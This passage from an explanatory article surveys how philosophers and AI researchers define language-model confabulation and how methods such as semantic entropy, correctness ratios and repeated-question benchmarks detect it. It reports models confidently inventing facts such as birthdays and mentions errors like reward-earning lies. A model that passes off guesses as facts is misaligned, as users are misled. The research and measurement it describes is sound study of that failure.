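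A model's errors are concentrated in certain kinds of question. Jacomy and Borra found that models gave much more consistent birth dates for famous people than for obscure ones, with a correlation of 0.72 between consistency and fame. The lower bound that Kalai and colleagues proved on errors about facts that appear only once in the training text suggests that this is because models have had little chance to learn facts about obscure people. Scott Logic also compares a false output to a die that lands on six six times in a row, which is rare but needs no special explanation. That comparison is misleading because a fair die always has the same chance of landing on six.

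The argument is more convincing to someone who thinks that a knower must aim at the truth, because predicting the next word isn't the same as aiming at the truth, even when the prediction is true. But on that view the correct answer "Paris" would also be a confabulation, and we would need another word for what is wrong with an invented birthday.

### Turning definitions of knowledge into tests

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and proposed a way to test a language model against each. They also asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, whether they agreed with the definitions.

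| Definition, and the philosopher cited for it | What a model would have to do | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief that fits one's other beliefs (Sartwell) | Answer correctly, accept everything that follows, and accept nothing that conflicts with it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief (Nozick) | Answer correctly, with sound reasoning or training text that supports the answer | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
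| A basic state that has no further definition (Williamson) | Have the fact in an internal "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Belief that results from intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | Answer correctly because of something like an aim at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Belief that helps one make correct predictions (Austin) | Answer correctly, and usually get relevant related facts right | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

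Several of these definitions exclude lucky guesses, but for different reasons. Sartwell holds that a guess isn't a belief, and Nozick that it lacks justification. Zagzebski requires that a person reach the truth *because* she formed the belief virtuously, whereas a lucky guess is right by accident. The survey left out what Sartwell's definition implies about related beliefs, so the 52% of computer scientists who agreed with the definition may have had plain true belief in mind.

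To show how the tests differ, Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, whether platypuses are mammals. It answered yes, but it also stated that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. Because of this contradiction, it failed the test based on Sartwell's definition. It passed the one based on Austin's, since most mammals don't lay eggs. It also passed the justification test, because when asked to explain step by step, it correctly described platypuses as unusual mammals that lay eggs.

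The first test seems too strict, as many people who know that platypuses are mammals would also say that mammals don't lay eggs. The justification test may be too easy, because a model can write a sensible explanation for an answer it reached in some other way, including by luck. The test based on Zagzebski's definition comes closest to separating knowing from guessing, but Fierro and colleagues regard how to carry it out as an open question. They suggest tracing an answer back to the training text, or looking inside the model for separate mechanisms for recalling facts and for guessing.

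The survey also asked whether language models currently know anything. Among the philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. When asked whether models could know things in theory, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists said yes. The respondents were volunteers recruited through mailing lists and personal contacts, and they were judging the models of 2024.

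### Being reliable without knowing why

Some philosophers think reliability isn't enough even for justification. Keith Lehrer imagined a man, Truetemp, whose surgeon has secretly put a thermometer in his head that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. One day he comes to believe, without checking, that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside. The belief comes from a very reliable process, but Lehrer thinks it is unjustified because Truetemp has no reason to trust it. Beddor finds it plausible that Truetemp also has evidence against his belief, since he knows that ordinary people can't sense the temperature so precisely.

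Hila argues that language models are in a similar position, in that they increasingly meet the reliabilist standard but lack what Hila calls reflective knowledge. Reflective knowledge requires access to the reasons for a belief and awareness of how reliable its source is. For example, someone can accept a theorem because mathematicians are reliable, but only someone who understands the proof has reflective knowledge of it.

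This standard is separate from the question of luck. Truetemp's beliefs about the temperature aren't lucky, even though he can't defend them. Still, a model that could distinguish its reliable answers from its unreliable ones would be more useful. Jacomy and Borra asked the April 2024 version of ChatGPT whether it knew a rock singer's birth date with certainty, and told it to give the date only if it did. Sometimes it answered yes and gave a date, and sometimes it answered that it couldn't provide one. Most often, its answer suggested that it didn't know the date but included one anyway.

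If the imaginary model detected that it was unreliable on obscure birthdays and abstained on all of them, its correct answers on the test would fall from 800 to 795, and its wrong answers from 200 to 42.

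## How AI researchers define confabulation, and where they conflict

AI researchers have to label thousands of answers, so they, unlike philosophers, need a definition of confabulation that they can check against each one. Their benchmarks usually come with an answer key, which makes falsity the easiest part of a definition to check. Most of their definitions include falsity, but researchers disagree about what else to require.

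Researchers also disagree about what "hallucination" means. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) examined 91 text-focused papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. The word meant any factual error in 40% of the papers, only confident or plausible errors in 35%, text unfaithful to a source document in 21%, and text that contradicts itself in 4%.

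Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 researchers who had been first authors on hallucination papers, before telling them about the team's proposal. All but one thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. When asked what matters most for classifying hallucinations, 19 of the 24 chose the distinction between a model lacking a fact and misapplying one it has.

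### Incorrect or ungrounded

Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, describe confabulations as "fluent but incorrect" in one place and "fluent but ungrounded" in another. Their opening example shows that an answer can be incorrect without being ungrounded. They asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, who the president of the United States is, and it gave the outdated answer "Joe Biden". When they added a false statement that Oliver Trump had won the 2024 election, the model named Oliver Trump, and its internal scores for the answer were higher than before. That answer is incorrect, but it is grounded in the statement they supplied. An answer can also be correct but ungrounded, as when a model guesses someone's birthday and happens to be right.

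In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues sampled 15 answers to each question and recorded the share that were correct. When they supplied passages containing plausible errors, the share often fell to nearly zero. They call the resulting wrong answers confabulations. A reliabilist might disagree, since relying on the supplied text usually leads to the right answer.

Other researchers define confabulation by a lack of knowledge. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* defines it as answering without enough knowledge to support the answer, so that repeated answers are arbitrary or inconsistent. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) borrows the clinical idea of provoked confabulation, in which a person answers a question without knowing the answer. In one of its examples, an answer about an American retirement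 account uses the right financial vocabulary but invents a flat 15% tax on withdrawals.

Neither of these definitions mentions falsity, so an answer that happens to be true can still count as confabulation. But applying them requires finding out what a model knows. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder narrow the term to made-up facts about entities the model doesn't know, and build a dataset to isolate that behaviour.

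### Wrong and arbitrary

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a 2024 paper by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, defines confabulations as fluent claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it depends on details that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed, which determines the random draws during sampling. The definition excludes misconceptions that a model picked up from its training text, lies that earn it a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. The researchers think these errors have different mechanisms, and in a blog post about the paper they say each needs its own solution.

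"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" defines confabulations as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Its main example doesn't quite fit that definition. A model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib answers correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others, and the paper's example includes the correct answers, which are only arbitrary. Elsewhere the paper describes confabulations simply as outputs with arbitrary meaning, which would include the correct answers. This description suits the paper's method better, because semantic entropy measures how widely repeated answers differ in meaning, whether or not any of them is true.

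### Wrong however one asks

Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" in almost the opposite sense, for errors that persist, even though the Oxford researcher Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers. They define a hallucination as a confident incorrect response, where "confident" means only that the model doesn't express uncertainty. They then ask the same question in other ways.

If any of these attempts gets the right answer, Kim and colleagues call the original error a semantic illusion, a name taken from research on people. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily say "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. If every attempt fails, the researchers call the error a confabulation and suppose that the model never learned the fact or can't retrieve it.

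The formal version assigns one label to each question. Kim and colleagues combine paraphrases that add no hints with different instructions and different sampling settings, such as temperature. They then apply four rules:

- If the answer to the original prompt is correct, the question counts as "not a hallucination", whatever happens under the other conditions.
- If that answer isn't correct but another condition produces a correct one, the label is semantic illusion.
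- If no condition produces a correct answer and at least one produces something like "I don't know", the label is expressed uncertainty, which isn't a hallucination.
- If every condition produces a wrong answer with no sign of uncertainty, the label is confabulation.

Kim and colleagues used AI to help write 30 paraphrases of each question, but found that about ten give nearly the same labels as all 30. Adding conditions can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so they treat the confabulation rate as an upper bound on how often the model can't access the fact.

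The second rule treats a single correct answer as evidence that the model has the knowledge. Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases didn't give the answer away, but a model can also be right by luck. A model guessing a birthday at random, independently each time, would have about a 3% chance of being right at least once in 10 attempts and about an 8% chance in 30. Combining 30 paraphrases with three instructions and five sampling settings gives 450 attempts, which would raise the chance to 71%. A model's answers to the same question are rarely independent, so the real figures would probably be lower. But on a yes-or-no question, even ten random guesses would almost always include a right one.

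The third rule can also produce labels that conflict with the definition of a hallucination as a confident incorrect response. Suppose a model confidently gives a false birthday in reply to the original question and nine paraphrases, but says "I don't know" to a tenth. The label is expressed uncertainty, so the false birthday doesn't count as a hallucination. If a model first says "I don't know" and then gets a paraphrase right, the label is semantic illusion, which counts as a hallucination. These conflicts arise because the definition applies to single responses, while the labels apply to questions.

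### Five patterns of answers

The table applies three definitions to the first answer in each of five patterns, assuming the model never expresses uncertainty. On the reliability account, a confabulation is an answer produced by an unreliable process, whether or not the answer is true.

| Answers to one question | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Reliability account |
|---|---|---|---|
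| Always right | Not a confabulation | Not a hallucination | Normally not a confabulation |
| The same wrong answer each time | Not a confabulation | Confabulation | Confabulation if it is a fixed guess, but not if a normally reliable process produced it |
| A different wrong answer each time | Confabulation | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Wrong first, but right on some rewordings | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Confabulation if right answers are rare |
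| Right first, but wrong on most rewordings | Not a confabulation, because it is true | Not a hallucination | Confabulation (a lucky answer) |

All three definitions count DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays as confabulations. The definitions conflict most directly over a wrong answer that the model repeats. If a model has learned a popular misconception and repeats it under every wording, Farquhar and colleagues exclude the error, while Kim and colleagues call it a confabulation. Their explanation, a missing or inaccessible memory, doesn't fit this case well, because the model may have learned a great deal about the subject, some of it false.

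The fourth pattern is common in Kim and colleagues' data. For a typical semantic illusion, Gemma 3 12B answered 17% of the 30 paraphrases correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 13%. A process that is wrong more than 80% of the time isn't reliable, even though the name "semantic illusion" suggests that the model knows the answer and slipped.

Suppose DeepSeek-V3 had given Kalai's real birthday first and then nine wrong dates, as in the last pattern. Kim and colleagues' first rule would label this "not a hallucination" because the first answer was correct. If one of the paraphrases that produced a wrong date had been the original prompt, the same ten answers would have been labeled a semantic illusion. The rule makes sense for counting the false answers users see, but it is less suitable for finding out what a model knows, because the label depends on which wording comes first.

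### Fourteen methods re-tested

Kim and colleagues used their labels to re-test 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They ran the methods on two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with factual questions that the models had to answer without looking anything up. They labelled the questions in two ways. The first used three instructions that asked for a short answer, and the second added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

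| Label, with ten paraphrases | Without the invitation | With the invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

Most of the confabulations disappeared when the models were explicitly invited to admit ignorance. This suggests the models often had some usable signal that they didn't know, although a single "I don't know" under any condition was enough to change the label.

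One of the paper's main findings is that existing methods correct semantic illusions much better than confabulations. Methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but at most 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations, but they too corrected more semantic illusions. Some of this gap is unsurprising, because the labels sort questions by whether the model can ever answer them. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods never saw the paraphrases, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't reword anything. So the result isn't true by definition, but the two groups of questions still differ in difficulty from the start.

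Second, detection methods flag expressed uncertainty more readily than hallucinations. Without the invitation, seven uncertainty-based detectors gave expressed uncertainty an average hallucination score of 0.61, compared with 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions. With the invitation, the detectors missed half of the remaining confabulations, though these occurred on only 4% of the questions and results varied widely between detectors.

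Kim and colleagues count a high score for expressed uncertainty as a failure because expressed uncertainty isn't a hallucination, but that seems too harsh. The detectors were given only the original question, and a single admission of ignorance elsewhere is enough for the label. With the invitation, nearly all the questions in this group were ones that the models had otherwise answered only with confident errors. A detector that flags such a question may be doing what its users want.

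The third finding is that the best signal depends on the type of error. The model's wording was best for detecting expressed uncertainty, and agreement among repeated answers was best for correcting semantic illusions. For confabulations, the model's internal activity was the most useful sign of uncertainty, because a confident false answer contains no verbal hint that it is wrong.

Kim and colleagues recommend reporting the three labels separately and trying other wordings of the question before adding outside knowledge. Of the 91 papers they examined, 15% both concluded that a model needed new knowledge and either clearly separated hallucination from uncertainty or used one to measure the other. Most of these papers did not test whether rewording the question would fix the error.

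### Confabulation as storytelling

In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) define the term as a "narrative impulse", a tendency to turn available information into a consistent story and make up plausible details where information runs out. They argue that this tendency can be valuable because people also use stories to make sense of things and communicate.

To test this, they scored replies from three dialogue datasets on a scale of 0 to 1, using a classifier trained on Reddit posts to recognise stories.

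| Collection | Average score, hallucinated | Average score, truthful |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | 0.655 | 0.638 |

Hallucinated replies were more story-like in all three datasets. The differences were large in FaithDial and BEGIN, but they are weak evidence about modern chatbots because people wrote FaithDial's original replies, and BEGIN mixes human replies with those of older models such as GPT-2. In HaluEval, where the hallucinated replies come from ChatGPT, there was almost no difference. Sui and colleagues also found that more story-like replies tended to be more coherent. With more than 65,000 replies, the link was statistically significant, but story-likeness explained almost none of the variation in coherence.

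Their definition also describes a tendency rather than a kind of error. A model can show this tendency without making a mistake, by turning well-documented facts into a good story, while an invented date given on its own, such as "3 July", contains hardly any story.

*The Character of Confabulation* treats elaborate detail as one of three clinical signs. It takes the signs, along with its labels "spontaneous" and "provoked", from a 1987 study by Kopelman of patients with Korsakoff syndrome and Alzheimer's disease. The paper turns the signs into three measurements:

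- **Confident delivery:** how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities are.
- **Elaboration:** a ratio intended to capture how much narrative detail surrounds the answer.
- **Failed self-monitoring:** the gap between the confidence the model reports and its actual confidence.

These measurements sort answers into six categories. On 50 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, the two sets of labels agreed substantially (a kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). With reasoning switched on, the small DeepSeek model produced "spontaneous" confabulations on 29% of questions and "provoked" ones on 37%.

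The agreement shows that a program can largely reproduce the researchers' judgements, but not that the two kinds of confabulation have different causes in a model. The measurements also don't compare repeated answers. A misconception that the model has learned and states confidently and at length could therefore count as a spontaneous confabulation, although Farquhar and colleagues would not call it a confabulation.

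### Guesses and bullshit

Scott Alexander's essay *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares a model to a student in an exam. A student who doesn't know who negotiated a land purchase could write "John Smith", the most common American name, and would very occasionally be right. Most students would be too embarrassed to do this on every question, but a model has no shame, and its training rewarded correct guesses, so it keeps guessing when people use it. The comparison is imperfect because a student can leave a question blank, while a model in pretraining has to predict every token.

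Alexander first planned to call these answers lies, citing evidence that features related to deception are active when models hallucinate. Friends talked him out of it because the model isn't hiding a better answer. He thinks the model gives its best guess while knowing that the guess is probably wrong. The effect of Kim and colleagues' invitation gives this view some support. "Guess" is also useful because it applies equally to right and wrong answers, though it doesn't fit a misconception that the model has learned.

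Other writers, like Scott Logic, focus on indifference to the truth. Wyatt's *Output first* traces the current debate to a 2024 paper by Hicks and colleagues, who divide Frankfurt's "bullshit" into two kinds: hard bullshit, which is intended to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, and soft bullshit, which isn't. Hicks and colleagues hold that language models produce at least the soft kind.

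Wyatt discusses three objections by Gunkel and Coghlan to calling language models' output bullshit. First, developers train some models to be correct, and these seem to track the truth to some extent, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. Second, the term compares a model to a person who could care about the truth but doesn't, and it is doubtful a model could care. Third, the definition makes everything a model says bullshit. Wyatt contrasts a ChatGPT reply listing five articles that don't exist, which seems to deserve the name, with a Claude report that found real flaws in a draft paper, which doesn't seem to.

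Wyatt proposes to judge the output instead, counting an assertion as bullshit if it is offered as a contribution to an inquiry but doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. By this standard, a correct birthday isn't bullshit even if the model guessed it, because the user learns what she wanted to know.

Wyatt separately defines *bullshitting* as running a process that produces bullshit more often than not. A model that guesses a birthday correctly is therefore bullshitting without producing any bullshit. This definition is close to the reliability account and attributes no attitudes to the model, but it sets a lower standard. Goldman's reliabilism requires a success rate well above 50%, whereas under Wyatt's definition a model that got 60% of obscure birthdays right and gave useless answers to the rest wouldn't be bullshitting.

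## Detecting arbitrary answers by asking again

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Tauman Kalai, which looked invented even to someone who didn't know the real date. A program can make the same check without an answer key by resampling, which means asking the same question many times and comparing the answers. The best-known version uses semantic entropy, a measure that Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, refining a method from their earlier conference paper.

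### How the calculation works

The program first asks the model the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1, so that the draws largely followed the model's own probabilities. They also sampled one answer at a temperature of 0.1, treated it as the model's best attempt, and marked that one right or wrong.

Next, the program groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that neither could be true without the other. "She was born on 15 June 1950" entails "She was born in 1950", but the second sentence doesn't entail the first because it doesn't give the exact date, so the two go into separate groups. The question counts as part of the context. "Paris" isn't a claim on its own, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris". In the main experiments,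 another language model, GPT-3.5, made these judgements. It compared each new answer with one member of each existing group, and an answer that matched none of them started a new group.

The program then estimates how likely each group is. The simplest estimate is the group's share of the answers, so a group with six of ten answers gets a probability of 0.6. Farquhar and colleagues call this the discrete version, and it works even when a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities. Their standard version adds up the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers in each group and rescales the totals to sum to 1. It also adjusts for length, since a long sentence is less probable than a short one with the same meaning. They concede that this adjustment has little theoretical justification. The two versions performed about equally well.

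The last step is to compute the entropy of the groups. If their probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, then:

Semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, and the entropy is measured in nats. For ten answers in groups of 6, 3 and 1, the three terms are 0.306, 0.361 and 0.230, for a total of about 0.90 nats. This is roughly the entropy of two and a half equally likely answers. If all ten answers have the same meaning, they form one group with a probability of 1, and the entropy is 0 because ln 1 is 0. If all ten have different meanings, the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

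With ten answers, the discrete version can't give more than 2.30 nats, even if the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 birthdays, which has an entropy of 5.90 nats. This seldom matters in practice, because 2.30 is already high enough to raise suspicion. The user still has to decide what score is too high.

### Why meanings work better than words

A model can word a correct answer in many ways. If it names Paris in ten different sentences, a program that compares exact wordings counts ten different answers and calculates an entropy of 2.30 nats, the same as for ten different birthdays. Grouping the answers by meaning reduces the entropy to 0 for Paris and leaves it at 2.30 for the birthdays.

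Farquhar and colleagues give two examples from LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, an open model from Meta. They asked which sector of construction includes refineries and power plants, and the model kept answering "industrial" in different sentences. Entropy over wordings wrongly flagged this answer, but semantic entropy didn't. When they asked what the protein STARD10 does, the model gave it a role in cell growth signalling, then in cell movement, then in the division of reproductive cells. Both measures correctly flagged these answers.

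Grouping by meaning can also go wrong. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model's answer was sometimes 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. Both were right, but the program put them in separate groups and flagged a confabulation. The program can also hide real disagreement by grouping answers that differ in meaning. In a blog post about the paper, the researchers describe a question about which organ encephalitis inflames. The program treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer, though only the first is right. The researchers recommend checking some groupings by hand before relying on the method.

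Later researchers have tried other ways of grouping answers. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) describes SINdex, a 2025 method that groups answers by how close together they are in a numerical representation of meaning and also accounts for how coherent each group is.

### The 2024 experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school arithmetic. Some of the sets come with passages that contain the answers. The researchers left the passages out because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them.

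They scored each method by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. The table gives the averages over the 30 combinations of model and question set.

| Method | What the suspicion score depends on | AUROC |
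|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | How widely ten answers spread over meanings | 0.790 |
| P(True) | How probable the model makes the reply "True" when asked to judge its own answer beside other sampled ones | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | How widely the answers spread over exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the network's internal state to predict errors | 0.687 |

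Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. The trained classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different set. Semantic entropy doesn't have this problem because it needs no training examples. P(True) improved as the models got larger, so Farquhar and colleagues thought it might match semantic entropy in more capable models. All six models date from 2023 and are far weaker than the ones people use now.

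An AUROC of 0.79 means that, given one right and one wrong answer, semantic entropy ranks them the wrong way round about one time in five. Farquhar and colleagues regard this score as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations, because the test counted every wrong answer, including the consistent errors that the method isn't meant to catch. That is fair, but the experiments had no separate label for confabulation. If an answer is arbitrary when it changes with the random seed, then semantic entropy measures arbitrariness almost by definition. The experiments established that arbitrary answers are wrong much more often than steady ones. This makes the method useful for deciding when to abstain, because a system that refuses the questions with the highest entropy gets a larger share of the remaining ones right.

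Longer texts need an extra step because a regenerated sentence may cover a different topic, such as a person's family instead of their job. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little else about them online, and extracted 150 factual claims. A program wrote questions to which each claim could be the answer, put each question to GPT-4 three more times, and computed the entropy over the new answers and the original claim. The average entropy across a claim's questions predicted false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. P(True) did slightly better than this average, but only once the system was rejecting more than a fifth of the claims.

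*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) simplifies this by resampling the whole text 25 times and sorting each version by whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The score is the entropy over those three groups. If all 25 versions contradicted the claim, they would form a single group, so the entropy would be 0 and the claim would look as safe as one that all 25 supported.

Resampling also takes more computation than answering once. The blog post estimates that semantic entropy takes about ten times as much, even though about five samples are usually enough, because the program also has to compare the samples. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues developed semantic entropy probes, a substitute that needs less computation. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions them among newer detection methods.

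Other tests have produced much lower scores. On the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone reached an AUROC of 0.595, only a little better than chance. SelfCheckGPT, which also looks for disagreement among sampled answers, reached 0.579 at best. BEACON's own detector combines semantic entropy with 30 other signals, including how stable an answer is when someone rewords the question, and its best run reached 0.825. Semantic entropy's score therefore varies between tests, including the 2024 test where it reached 0.79. It can depend, among other things, on how many of a model's errors are consistent.

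### Consistent mistakes

If a model gives the same wrong birthday ten times, its semantic entropy is 0, just as it is when the model names Paris ten times. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't help with such errors, many of which Kim and colleagues would call confabulations.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that when LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, answered general knowledge questions ten times each, all ten outputs were identical for about 12% of its hallucinations. The share of hallucinations that entropy misses is probably larger, because ten differently worded versions of the same mistake also have an entropy of 0.

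*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) studies confident answers from models trained to follow instructions. More than 68% of one class of confident errors persisted across ten resamplings. The paper also tested whether agreement among resampled answers could separate right answers from wrong ones when the model had assigned its answer a probability of at least 0.95. The AUROC was 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

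Part of that failure follows from how the paper selected the answers. They barely vary, so their variation is unlikely to reveal much. If a model puts 95% of its probability on one answer, ten resamples will all repeat it about 60% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. At 99%, they will all repeat it about 90% of the time. The result still matters to users, because confident errors are the ones they are least likely to question. The small probability left for other tokens was a better guide, with AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.732.

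"Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning" proposes changing the model instead of the detector. It trains the model to prefer varied sets of answers to repetitive ones, in the hope that its answers will visibly disagree when it is only guessing. This could help where one guess is slightly more likely than the others and so keeps appearing. It seems less promising for a misconception that the model has learned thoroughly, which it might just reword.

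### Correct answers among scattered ones

Semantic entropy can also be high when an answer is right. In the example with groups of 6, 3 and 1, it is 0.90 nats whichever group contains the correct answer. A user who asks once has a 60% chance of getting the correct answer if it is in the group of six, but only a 10% chance if it is the single one. In the first case, a system that refuses to answer such questions will usually withhold a correct answer.

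AUROC counts both kinds of correct answer as false alarms. On the reliability account, the second kind is not a false alarm, because a process that is wrong nine times in ten reached the right answer by luck. The first is harder to judge, because a 60% success rate may not be high enough to count as reliable. Entropy alone doesn't distinguish the two kinds.

A question may also have several right answers. A model asked to name a French city could give ten different correct answers and reach the maximum score of 2.30 nats. Farquhar and colleagues don't try to distinguish between uncertainty caused by a lack of knowledge and uncertainty in the subject matter itself. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) adds that a high score doesn't show why a model is uncertain. The model may never have learned the fact, or may have failed to use the relevant information.

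### Counting the correct answers

If the right answer is available, one can count how often the model gives it. Zhou and colleagues sampled 15 answers to each question, had GPT-4.1 mini mark them, and called the share of right answers the correctness ratio. They counted a model's answers to a question as "mostly correct" if the ratio was above 0.6 (at least ten right answers out of 15) and "mostly wrong" if it was below 0.4 (five or fewer).

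The ratio separates cases that semantic entropy can't, and vice versa. The table shows both for ten answers to a question with one right answer.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Correctness ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All the same and right | 0 | 1 |
| All the same and wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Groups of 6, 3 and 1, with the six right | 0.90 | 0.6 |
| Groups of 6, 3 and 1, with the one right | 0.90 | 0.1 |
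| All different, with one right | 2.30 | 0.1 |
| All different and all wrong | 2.30 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues take a low ratio as a sign that the model doesn't understand or hasn't memorised the fact. But the table shows that a model can have a ratio of 0 either because it invents a new answer each time or because it has learned a falsehood and repeats it.

They learned more by comparing ratios for the same question under different conditions. Their 3,000 questions came from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, two collections that include supporting passages. Three small models answered each question with no passage, with the accurate passage, and with a version of the passage containing plausible errors. The ratios varied widely from question to question when the models had no passage, but most were near 1 when they had an accurate one.

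Some questions went from mostly wrong to mostly correct when the models got the accurate passage, apparently because the models had lacked the fact but could use it once they had it. Other questions went from mostly correct to mostly wrong when the models got the misleading passage. A lack of knowledge doesn't explain these errors, since the models could answer the questions unaided. The models' uncertainty about their next tokens also stayed low, so a detector that looks for disagreement among repeated answers would probably miss many of these errors.

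The correctness ratio needs an answer key, so someone asking a chatbot for a fact they don't know can't use it to check the answer. The ratio is more useful for testing models in advance.

### Easy questions, many times

Google DeepMind released a benchmark of this kind on 24 November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes its 544 questions, which most people would find easy. The benchmark tests whether a model gets them right every time. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture aren't steaming. The questions are grouped into sets of four closely related versions.

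Under conventional scoring, the top five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, and 100% when one success in repeated attempts was enough. But when a model had to be right on every attempt at every version in a family, they passed only 85.8% of the families on average. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon. Among the 12 models that Kelly and colleagues charted, the lowest score was 18.6%.

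The top models' errors don't seem to be scattered at random. Each family has four versions, and each version is attempted four times, which makes 16 answers. A model that was right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 right in only 61% of families. The top models averaged 85.8%, which suggests that their errors cluster in certain families and that they are very dependable on the rest. Many of the error-prone families involve pictures, and questions with pictures account for 73% of the wrong answers across all the models. More reasoning time helped much less with these questions than with text.

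Two definitions of confabulation can give different results for these failures. If a model reads a sign correctly on 15 attempts and wrongly on the sixteenth, the wrong answer is both false and arbitrary, so it fits Farquhar and colleagues' definition. On the reliability account, it looks more like a rare slip by a reliable process. That would not be true of errors in a family that the model fails half the time.

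The scores don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four attempts. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to send in more everyday questions that current models get wrong by 15 December.

### The same questions every day

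For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact had fact checkers and data scientists put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, as a regular user might. They judged the answers on consistency, factual accuracy, timeliness, openness about sources and uncertainty, and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods surrounding the more sensitive political questions, but there were a handful of clear failures of consistency.

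TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the findings, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok and gives several examples. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots correctly said 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, on some days but said 2022 on others. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

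Both wrong answers had once been right, since England's women also won the championship in 2022 and Starmer had been prime minister. The chatbots were presenting old facts as current ones, which is different from inventing a birthday. Another error was not arbitrary and had an even clearer source. On 4 August, Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. It had subtracted July's arrivals from a running total but not those of 1 August, which the total also included.

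Changes from one day to the next are also harder to interpret than differences between ten answers sampled in a row. The random draw changes in both cases, but over a day the web pages a chatbot finds, the model behind it and the facts themselves may change too. In a separate trial, Full Fact asked Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about false claims just before publishing its own fact checks, and found 39 major errors in five months. When it asked again after publication, some of the chatbots gave the right answer, often citing Full Fact's article.

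## Telling a false belief from a gap filled by guessing

When a model repeats one wrong birthday, resampling can't show whether it has learned that date or keeps making the same guess. The difference matters because a learned falsehood needs correcting, while a model that is guessing could answer "I don't know" instead.

### A behavioural test for belief

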